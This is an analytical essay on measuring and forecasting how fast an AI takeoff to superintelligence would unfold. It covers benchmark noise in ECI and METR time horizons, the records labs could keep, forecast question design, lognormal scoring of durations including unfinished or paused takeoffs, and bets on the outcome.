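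Epoch AI found clear acceleration in several of four measures of AI ability, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024, and METR's time horizon grew 40% faster after October 2024. These dates are six months apart, more than four times the length of a six-week takeoff. Epoch AI also warns that its measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

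The ECI comparison used about two years of scores on each side of the bend, and a shorter record is much harder to interpret. The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to METR's time horizons, including steady growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off. The data hardly favour any of these curves over the others, although their forecasts are very different. So anyone who sees acceleration in a few recent points is relying largely on prior beliefs.

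### How much six weeks would change the scores

At the recent public pace of 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points (14 × 42/365). The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score was 6.5 points wide. In Epoch AI's table of earlier record-holders, most intervals are between 5 and 9 points wide, and one is nearly 13. A single score is therefore too imprecise to detect six weeks of progress at the normal pace.

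Suppose an evaluator scores one model on 10 March and another on 21 April, each with a 90% interval 6.5 points wide, the same as Claude Fable 5's. Such an interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so each score has a standard error of 6.5 / (2 × 1.645), or about 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, and its 90% interval extends 4.6 points in each direction. To be fairly sure that progress had sped up, the evaluator would need to see a gain of 6.2 points (the usual 1.6 plus 4.6), which is 3.9 times the usual pace.

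| Pace of progress | ECI gain in six weeks | Growth of the time horizon in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.6 points | 1.3 times |
| Double | 3.2 points | 1.7 times |
| Tenfold | 16 points | 14 times |

A doubling of the pace of progress, which is about what METR found at Anthropic, would therefore be undetectable over six weeks. The extra progress would take about four months to reach 4.6 points, and the evaluator would then have only a 50% chance of detecting it. A tenfold pace would be obvious, as would a year of progress in six weeks, which is a gain of 14 points. At that pace, the extra gain would pass 4.6 points after about 16 days, so an evaluator who scored a new model on 6 April would probably notice.

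The calculation assumes that tests exist that are hard enough to measure the gain. Bot Mutiny reports METR's observation that Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks. If the model surpasses the hardest test during a takeoff, the scores will understate its gain when that gain is largest.

The scale can also change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the new model's AECI score from 11 tests instead of the 25 it had used before. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that a statistician who works on the ECI found that the scores of all the models on the new plot had changed slightly. Slight changes matter little in a comparison over several years, but they could hide or double an expected gain of 1.6 points.

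The time horizon is less able to detect a change over such a short period. *METR Time Horizons* puts its recent growth at about tenfold a year, so a 12-hour horizon would normally grow to just under 16 hours in six weeks. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the estimate was double that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Doubling in two months is much faster than growing tenfold a year, but the interval is so wide that the apparent doubling could be measurement error.

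If two horizons had independent errors of that size, the second would have to be about eight times the first before we could distinguish the acceleration from measurement error. Reaching that level in six weeks would require about eight times the usual pace of progress. Ten times the usual pace would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 170 hours, which would be a large enough change to detect, but only if someone had already timed people on month-long tasks.

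Both calculations may be too pessimistic when the models being compared take exactly the same tests. A test that is unusually easy for one Claude model may also be unusually easy for the next, and errors that both scores share cancel out when we subtract one from the other. A company comparing its own models on fixed tests could therefore detect smaller changes than outsiders who rely on public scores.

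### Gaps between models

Even a perfect test can't detect improvement between models if there is only one model to test. Epoch AI's table lists seven successive record-holders among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The gaps between them ranged from 22 to 96 days and averaged 48. A random six-week period in those months had about a 26% chance of containing no new record. Public records have come at about the same rate in 2026.

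Internal models fill some of the gaps, but even with the three that Anthropic finished between July and October, there are only one or two new models to test in six weeks. Companies could get more readings by scoring checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

Using checkpoints also makes it ambiguous which version of a model to count. METR's graph appears to show two Anthropic models twice, in earlier and later versions. dprkay put the difference between versions at 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current pace of 29 points a year. Choosing one version over the other could therefore move the start or end of a six-week takeoff by about half its length.

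Economic statistics are less frequent still: two six-week takeoffs would fit between one quarterly GDP figure and the next.

### What companies would have to record

More frequent scores make a six-week change easier to detect, though by less than one might expect. The next table gives the smallest extra gain over six weeks that would be detectable at 90% confidence, again assuming independent errors of 2 points and steady progress during the period.

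| When the evaluator scores a model | Extra ECI gain needed | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start and the end | 4.6 points | 3.9 times the usual |
| Every week | 3.7 points | 3.3 times |
| Every day | 1.7 points | Twice |

Daily scores could reveal a doubling within six weeks, but they would repeat many of the same errors because each model would take the same tests as the one before. A company also may not have a better model every day. Weekly scores are a sensible compromise that would show a fast takeoff early and make a single jump easier to distinguish from a steady change of pace.

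An outside evaluator should run these tests on the company's best internal model and on any new checkpoint that staff start using. The tests should stay the same, and some should be far too hard for the first model. If the evaluator has to replace a test, it should also score the older models on the replacement. This requires more access than METR had at Anthropic, where METR relied on the company's own scores.

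The company should log the day most of its staff get access to each model. METR's study used this date for unreleased models, and it is probably better than the end of training, because a model can't speed up much research until researchers have it. The company should also log when each training run began and ended, to help establish the generation time. The evaluator could check these entries against the company's computer records.

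Explaining a change of pace requires other figures, but these don't have to be weekly. Monthly counts of research staff and of the chips used for training and for experiments would help separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring and spending. Every new model should also attempt, without human help, the fixed research projects that define the start condition. Staff polls are easy enough to run every month, but their wording should stay the same.

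McCandlish's objection to publishing what drives the speed-up is weaker when only a score and a date are published. METR's public graph already includes scores for several unreleased Anthropic models. A company could keep its methods secret and still agree in advance to let the evaluator publish each weekly score within a few days, giving up any right to redact it. Without such an agreement, the evaluator might know on 6 April that a takeoff was under way while everyone else was still waiting for the next public model.

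## Writing "six weeks" as a forecast and scoring it

If an evaluator publishes weekly scores, a forecaster can write the "six weeks" claim so that a stranger could tell whether it came true. The table does this separately for a takeoff in ability and a takeoff in the economy. The forecasts in the last row are only examples, and someone who disagrees with them can change those numbers and keep the rest.

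| | Ability | Economic impact |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of blind comparisons that an AI wins against leading human teams in 20 fields of cognitive work | Yearly growth of world output, after inflation |
| The clock starts | On the first day a leading company uses a model that does a fixed set of AI research projects, without human researchers, at least as well as the company's researchers do them without AI | On 1 January of the first year with growth of at least 5% |
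| The clock stops | On the first day a leading company uses a model that wins at least 95% of the comparisons in 19 of the 20 fields | On 31 December of the first year with growth of at least 20% |
| First milestone | A model scores 14 ECI points above the starting model (expected by day 14) | Output grows by at least 10% in a year |
| Second milestone | A model wins 95% of comparisons with the best human AI researchers (expected by day 27) | World energy use grows by at least 10% in a year |
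| Whose systems count | Any leading company's, released or not | Everyone's, through their effect on output |
| Data | The evaluator's tests, the company's log of first use, and saved models | World Bank figures as they stand two years later |
| Judge | An outside evaluator, with a panel of three for disputes | The same panel |
| Deadline | Start by the end of 2035, final scoring five years after the start | Start by the end of 2050, final scoring thirty years after the start |
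| If the start never comes | Nobody scores the duration | Nobody scores the duration |
| If governments or companies pause development | A pause of more than seven days closes the question without a score, but milestones already reached still count | The clock keeps running |
| Forecast | Median 6 weeks, 80% interval 2 to 18 weeks | Median 6 years, 80% interval 2 to 18 years |

The first milestone, a gain of fourteen points, is deliberately easy. It equals one year of progress at the recent public pace, and anyone who expects superintelligence within six weeks should expect at least that much in the first two weeks.

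For "leading company", the table can borrow a definition from *Long list of AI questions*: a lab that, in the past two years, has done a training run using at least 1% as much computation as the largest ever at the time. A government project would count too, if the evaluator found out about it. The events that start and stop the clock can happen at different companies.

The economic version uses years because output figures can't show a change over six weeks. It takes its growth thresholds from Davidson, along with his rule that recovery from a war or disaster doesn't count. Energy use is a check on the output figures, which depend on how statisticians weight goods that have become very cheap. The clock keeps running during a pause because a forecast of economic impact has to allow for regulation.

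Choosing a judge for the forecast is hard. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" to make subjective judgements when a question's wording doesn't settle the answer. The olympiad market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, relied on either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledging that an AI had succeeded, and traders still argued about whether a gold-level score on the previous year's problems would count. For a takeoff forecast, forecasters on each side could choose one member of a three-person panel, and those two could choose the third. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of graded predictions, asks the AI models Sol and Fable whether each prediction has come true. This is cheap and quick, but in a takeoff the AI would be judging events that involve it or its successors.

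If nobody meets the start condition by the deadline, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, because it covered only what would happen after the start. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone's money if the condition doesn't come true. Asking an AI avoids the refunds, and AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods.

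### Questions that forecasters have already answered

Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public, has had a question about takeoff duration since December 2021. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), forecasters estimate the time between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI.

The clock starts when a single system can pass four tests, which Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets out:

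- It passes for human in a conversation test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on questions that use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, having seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

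The system must also be able to explain its answers, so that four separate programs joined together don't qualify. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The official date is the day someone publicly describes the system's abilities, which may be months after a company first used it.

These criteria have become a poor measure of AI capability. AI achieved gold-level scores at the mathematical olympiad in 2025, yet in 2026 the median forecast for weak AGI was still September 2027. Much of the delay probably comes from the detailed resolution requirements. A company may be unable to show that its model has seen fewer than ten SAT papers, and judges in a conversation test can identify a model by its polite refusal to discuss chemical weapons. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award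 a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "ambiguous".

The criterion for the end is far more demanding. A superintelligent AI has to be able to do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or learn to do so within seven days. This includes professional sport and preparing food, so even an AI that surpassed everyone at intellectual work would also have to design robots that could play as well as the best athletes. Testing whether it can learn a task in time could take the full seven days, a sixth of the six-week takeoff claimed in 2010.

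The median answer to casens' Metaculus question has moved little. It was 42 months in late 2024, with 283 forecasters, then 30 months in mid-2025 and 33 that autumn. In 2026 it was 28.1 months, with 357 forecasters and the middle half of the probability between 8.45 and 117 months. The mid-2025 distribution also had long tails, with 1.2% on a takeoff of less than about a day and 12.1% on one of more than fifty years.

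The site's forecasts are not fully consistent. Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, but the median date for a stronger form of AGI is November 2030. A superintelligent AI by the site's definition ought to qualify as AGI, so it shouldn't come first. The mismatch was once larger. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a reader noticed eleven years between weak and strong AGI but only about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. Someone replied that this was a known inconsistency and doubted that crowd forecasts had ever been shown to be reliable over such long periods. Part of the current mismatch may be harmless, because medians don't necessarily add up when some outcomes are very late, and because about five times as many people answered the questions about dates as the one about the interval. But anyone who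 quotes "28 months" should know that the site's dates imply a longer wait.

Metaculus forecasters also seem to expect a slow economic takeoff. For world economic growth five years after AGI, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% a year and an upper quartile of 11.6%. They therefore saw less than a 25% chance of growth reaching the 20% that would stop the economic clock.

By contrast, a market on Manifold, a prediction market site, defines neither AGI nor superintelligence. Users bet on whether six months or less will pass between the site declaring that AGI exists and declaring that superintelligence does, and monthly user polls decide both declarations. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. The polls settle who judges, but they measure how quickly opinion changes, and monthly polling could misdate both the start and the end of the interval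 by weeks.

Questions about future opinion are also easy to misread. FRI revised *Introducing LEAP*, which presents its panel of AI experts, after critics found an error in how it described a question to be settled by the panel's own later views. A forecast that "60% of the panel will think takeoff was fast" predicts how many panelists will hold that view, not the probability of a fast takeoff.

### METR's pilot study

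In a 2025 pilot, METR and FRI tried to ask more carefully about the effects of faster AI research (METR, 2025). The participants were 8 people who knew AI forecasting well and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that pace, a year of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take four months.

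The question specifies its quantity in detail. It even allows about three months to adapt the old methods to the extra computation they would need to match a newer model. To decide whether two models matched, a panel of experts would judge their economic value, but the panel was only theoretical, so nobody could have settled a dispute. METR also found signs that participants had understood the terms differently.

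| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold pace before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

So the groups nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could do month-long research better than people. They expected much less from success on day-long tasks, because many already thought AI would master those by 2027. This is encouraging for a start condition based on long, open-ended research projects.

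The groups disagreed about what would follow. They estimated the chances of extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold pace raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold pace to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. The medians are fragile because there were only eighteen participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

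The pilot can provide little evidence about "six weeks" because a two-year period would count whether progress ran at three times the usual pace throughout or came almost entirely in one six-week burst.

### From "six weeks" to a distribution

A forecast of exactly 42 days is almost certain to be wrong. A yes-or-no forecast of "six weeks or less" is easy to score, but it treats a takeoff of 43 days the same as one of ten years. Forecasters can avoid both problems by giving a probability distribution over all possible durations.

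Suppose forecaster A has a median of 6 weeks and an 80% interval of 2 to 18 weeks. A thinks there is a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 2 weeks and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 18. Forecaster B has a median of 52 weeks and an 80% interval of 13 to 208. The ends of each interval are the median divided and multiplied by the same number, which is 3 for A and 4 for B. A lognormal distribution has this property because the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve.

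To give these numbers, the 2010 commenter would have had to say what he meant by "six weeks". If he was 90% sure that takeoff would take at most six weeks, a distribution with A's spread would have a median of two weeks.

The upper end of an 80% interval is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the spread σ of each distribution is

σ(A) = ln(18/6) / 1.28 = 0.857

σ(B) = ln(208/52) / 1.28 = 1.082

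We can use these to calculate the chance of any duration. A gives a 50% chance of six weeks or less, and B gives 2.3%. Fitting the same kind of curve to the lower quartile and median on Metaculus gives about 4.5%, though that duration starts from a much weaker AI.

Forecasters should state a median and an interval instead of an average. B's average is 93 weeks because a few very long takeoffs pull it up, so "B expects a year" and "B expects nearly two years" could describe the same beliefs. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) also prove, in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, that medians and intervals, unlike averages, can still be scored fairly when some events haven't happened by the deadline. The average depends on how long the latest cases take, which is still unknown at that point.

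### Scoring a takeoff that has finished

Suppose the takeoff lasts 26 weeks, as it did from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in the invented history. To score A and B, we find how many standard deviations 26 weeks is from each median (z) and then the height of each curve at that point, which is the probability density:

z = ln(t/m) / σ

f(t) = e^(−z²/2) / (t × σ × √(2π))

Here t is the actual duration and m is the forecaster's median.

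| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| z | ln(26/6) / 0.857 = 1.71 | ln(26/52) / 1.082 = −0.64 |
| Probability density per week | 0.0041 | 0.0116 |
| Logarithmic score | 5.49 | 4.46 |

The density is roughly the chance the forecaster gave to takeoff ending in that week, so A gave it about 0.4% and B about 1.2%. B's density was 2.8 times A's.

The logarithmic score is −ln f(t), and lower is better. B's score is lower by 1.03, the logarithm of 2.8, because its density at t is 2.8 times that of the other forecast. Measuring time in days instead of weeks would divide both densities by seven and raise both scores by the same amount, so the difference would stay the same.

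Rewarding forecasters for the density itself, rather than its logarithm, would encourage them to sound more certain than they are. Taggart and colleagues show this with 10,000 simulated products that eventually fail. One forecaster, Hannah, knows how far each product has got and the true odds for the rest of its life. Another, Penny, has the same information but thinks the rest will take half as long on average as it really does. Rewarding the density puts Penny ahead because her forecasts are narrower, while the logarithmic score correctly puts Hannah ahead. The logarithmic score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

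*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposes a gentler score for medical forecasts because the logarithmic score "harshly penalizes" predictions that are confident and wrong. If the takeoff lasted two years, B's density would be about 160 times A's. But if it lasted exactly six weeks, A's density would be 9.3 times B's, and A would score better for any duration up to about 17 weeks.

### Scoring one that hasn't finished

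If the takeoff is still going after 26 weeks, its duration is unknown, but A and B had already given probabilities that it would last this long. These are the areas under their curves beyond 26 weeks, 4.4% for A and 73.9% for B, so B's probability is 17 times A's. The logarithmic score is now −ln(0.044) = 3.13 for A and −ln(0.739) = 0.30 for B.

B's lead of 17 is much larger than 2.8 because the unfinished takeoff might still last for years, which B thought quite likely and A thought almost impossible. If the takeoff ends the next day, B's lead falls back to about 2.8. The final score replaces the earlier one, because adding the two would count the first 26 weeks twice.

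Scoring only finished takeoffs would be simpler, but it would favour forecasters who expect everything to be quick. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, about 21% of the products had failed after four months. Scoring only those put Penny ahead of Hannah, even with a rule that is proper when every product has failed. *Countdown Regression* describes its gentler score as proper, but that score has a similar fault and also ranked Penny first after two simulated months.

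A can reduce the penalty by allowing for a takeoff that never finishes. If A assigns 10% to "never" and spreads the other 90% as before, A's probability of an unfinished takeoff at 26 weeks rises from 4.4% to 13.9%, and B's advantage falls from a factor of 17 to about 5. If the takeoff does end in six weeks, the density A gave to that outcome is only a tenth lower than before.

Pauses are harder to handle. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, allow observation to stop at a random time, but they assume that the stopping time gives no further information about how long the event would have taken. This assumption holds when a clinical trial ends on schedule, but not when a government halts AI development because it is going frighteningly fast.

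Suppose such a halt comes after five weeks. B gave a 98.5% chance that takeoff would last longer than that and A gave 58.4%, so scoring the takeoff as merely unfinished would favor B by a factor of 1.7. But the halt may have happened only because takeoff was as fast as A expected. The panel therefore closes the ability question without a score after a long pause. The drawback is that this rule discards takeoffs of the kind A expected. Forecasters should also give a separate probability that a pause will come within the first six weeks, which the panel can score whether or not it scores the ability question.

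### One takeoff is not a track record

If you thought A and B equally credible beforehand, a takeoff of 26 weeks should raise your confidence in B over A to about 74%. It wouldn't show that B is calibrated, meaning that events B gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking that requires many forecasts, and there will probably be only one takeoff.

Suppose an overconfident forecaster's 80% intervals contain the right answer only 60% of the time. On any single question, the answer will still probably fall inside the interval. With twenty independent questions, this forecaster has only about a 5% chance of getting sixteen or more answers inside the intervals, while a calibrated one has a 63% chance. But questions about AI are rarely independent. If progress is faster than everyone expected, a forecaster may miss ten of them for the same reason, so it takes more than twenty questions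 to learn this much.

The milestones provide some evidence during the takeoff. If 65% of the time comes before the second milestone, as in the timetable for the six weeks, A's median for reaching it is 3.9 weeks and B's is 33.8. With the same spreads as before, A gave a 20% chance that no model would reach it within eight weeks, and B gave 91%. That outcome would favour B by a factor of 4.5, whereas the absence of superintelligence after eight weeks would favour B by a factor of only 2.6. Once a model reaches the milestone, A and B should make new forecasts for the remaining time. The panel can then add the scores for the two stages without counting anything twice.

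Evidence from before the takeoff is more useful for deciding whom to believe. FRI has checked 38 near-term questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so a reader can't use their accuracy so far to choose between them on long-range risk.

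Short-range questions can also quickly reveal a mistake that forecasters share. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter cautioned that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's total of five was only two more.

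People who forecast one year well may still be wrong about takeoff. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. We can use their 2025 forecasts to judge whether they understand the current pace, but a six-week takeoff depends on what happens after AI takes over the research. The best short-range questions for A and B would therefore be about what their durations depend on, such as how long a leading company takes to train and deploy each new model, or how much research speeds up when researchers get a better model.

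### Betting on it

Betting on a forecast discourages vague terms, because people read the terms closely when their own money is at stake. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Vasco Grilo offers to bet $10,000, adjusted for inflation, against superintelligence by the end of 2028. He pays if the Metaculus question about superintelligence resolves clearly by then, and the other person pays him in January 2029 if it hasn't resolved.

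One reader objected that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to be a disaster. They would lose real money if they were wrong and win money they couldn't use if they were right. Grilo replied that a later deadline could compensate for this. Suppose you think you have a 60% chance of winning, but only an 80% chance of being paid if you win. Your expected profit is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08

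or 8% of the stake, which is $800. If the chance of useful payment falls below two thirds, the same bet loses money on average. So someone can sincerely expect superintelligence by 2028 and still sensibly refuse the bet, although one participant in the discussion suspected that people were refusing because they didn't really believe it.

Another reader worried that the Metaculus question might resolve ambiguously, because it measures the time from weak AGI, which is badly defined. Grilo answered that this would be neutral, since no money would change hands. But the ambiguity is much more likely to matter if superintelligence arrives, when it would cancel a payment Grilo would otherwise owe. A 20% chance of that would turn the 8% profit into a 1.6% loss.

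The objecting reader suggested that Grilo hand over the $10,000 now and get it back with his winnings in 2029 if the world was still in order. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a similar bet that Grilo made with Colbourn, who was very worried about AI. That bet runs until the end of 2027.

A and B could agree on terms for a bet more easily than most people, because they disagree so much about the forecast. Suppose B pays A £80 if the takeoff lasts six weeks or less, and A pays B £20 if it lasts longer. B expects to gain about £18. A expects to gain £30 if money keeps its value, and would break even if there were only a 25% chance that the winnings would be worth having.

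Advance payment works less well for a duration than for a date. If B pays on the day the clock starts and A is right, A has only six weeks to spend the money. B could pay today instead, but the start may be years away or never come, and A would then have to repay B with interest. They would do better to bet on whether, before the clock starts, a leading company gets its generation time below two weeks. That has to happen for a six-week takeoff to be plausible, and the winner should still have time to spend the money.
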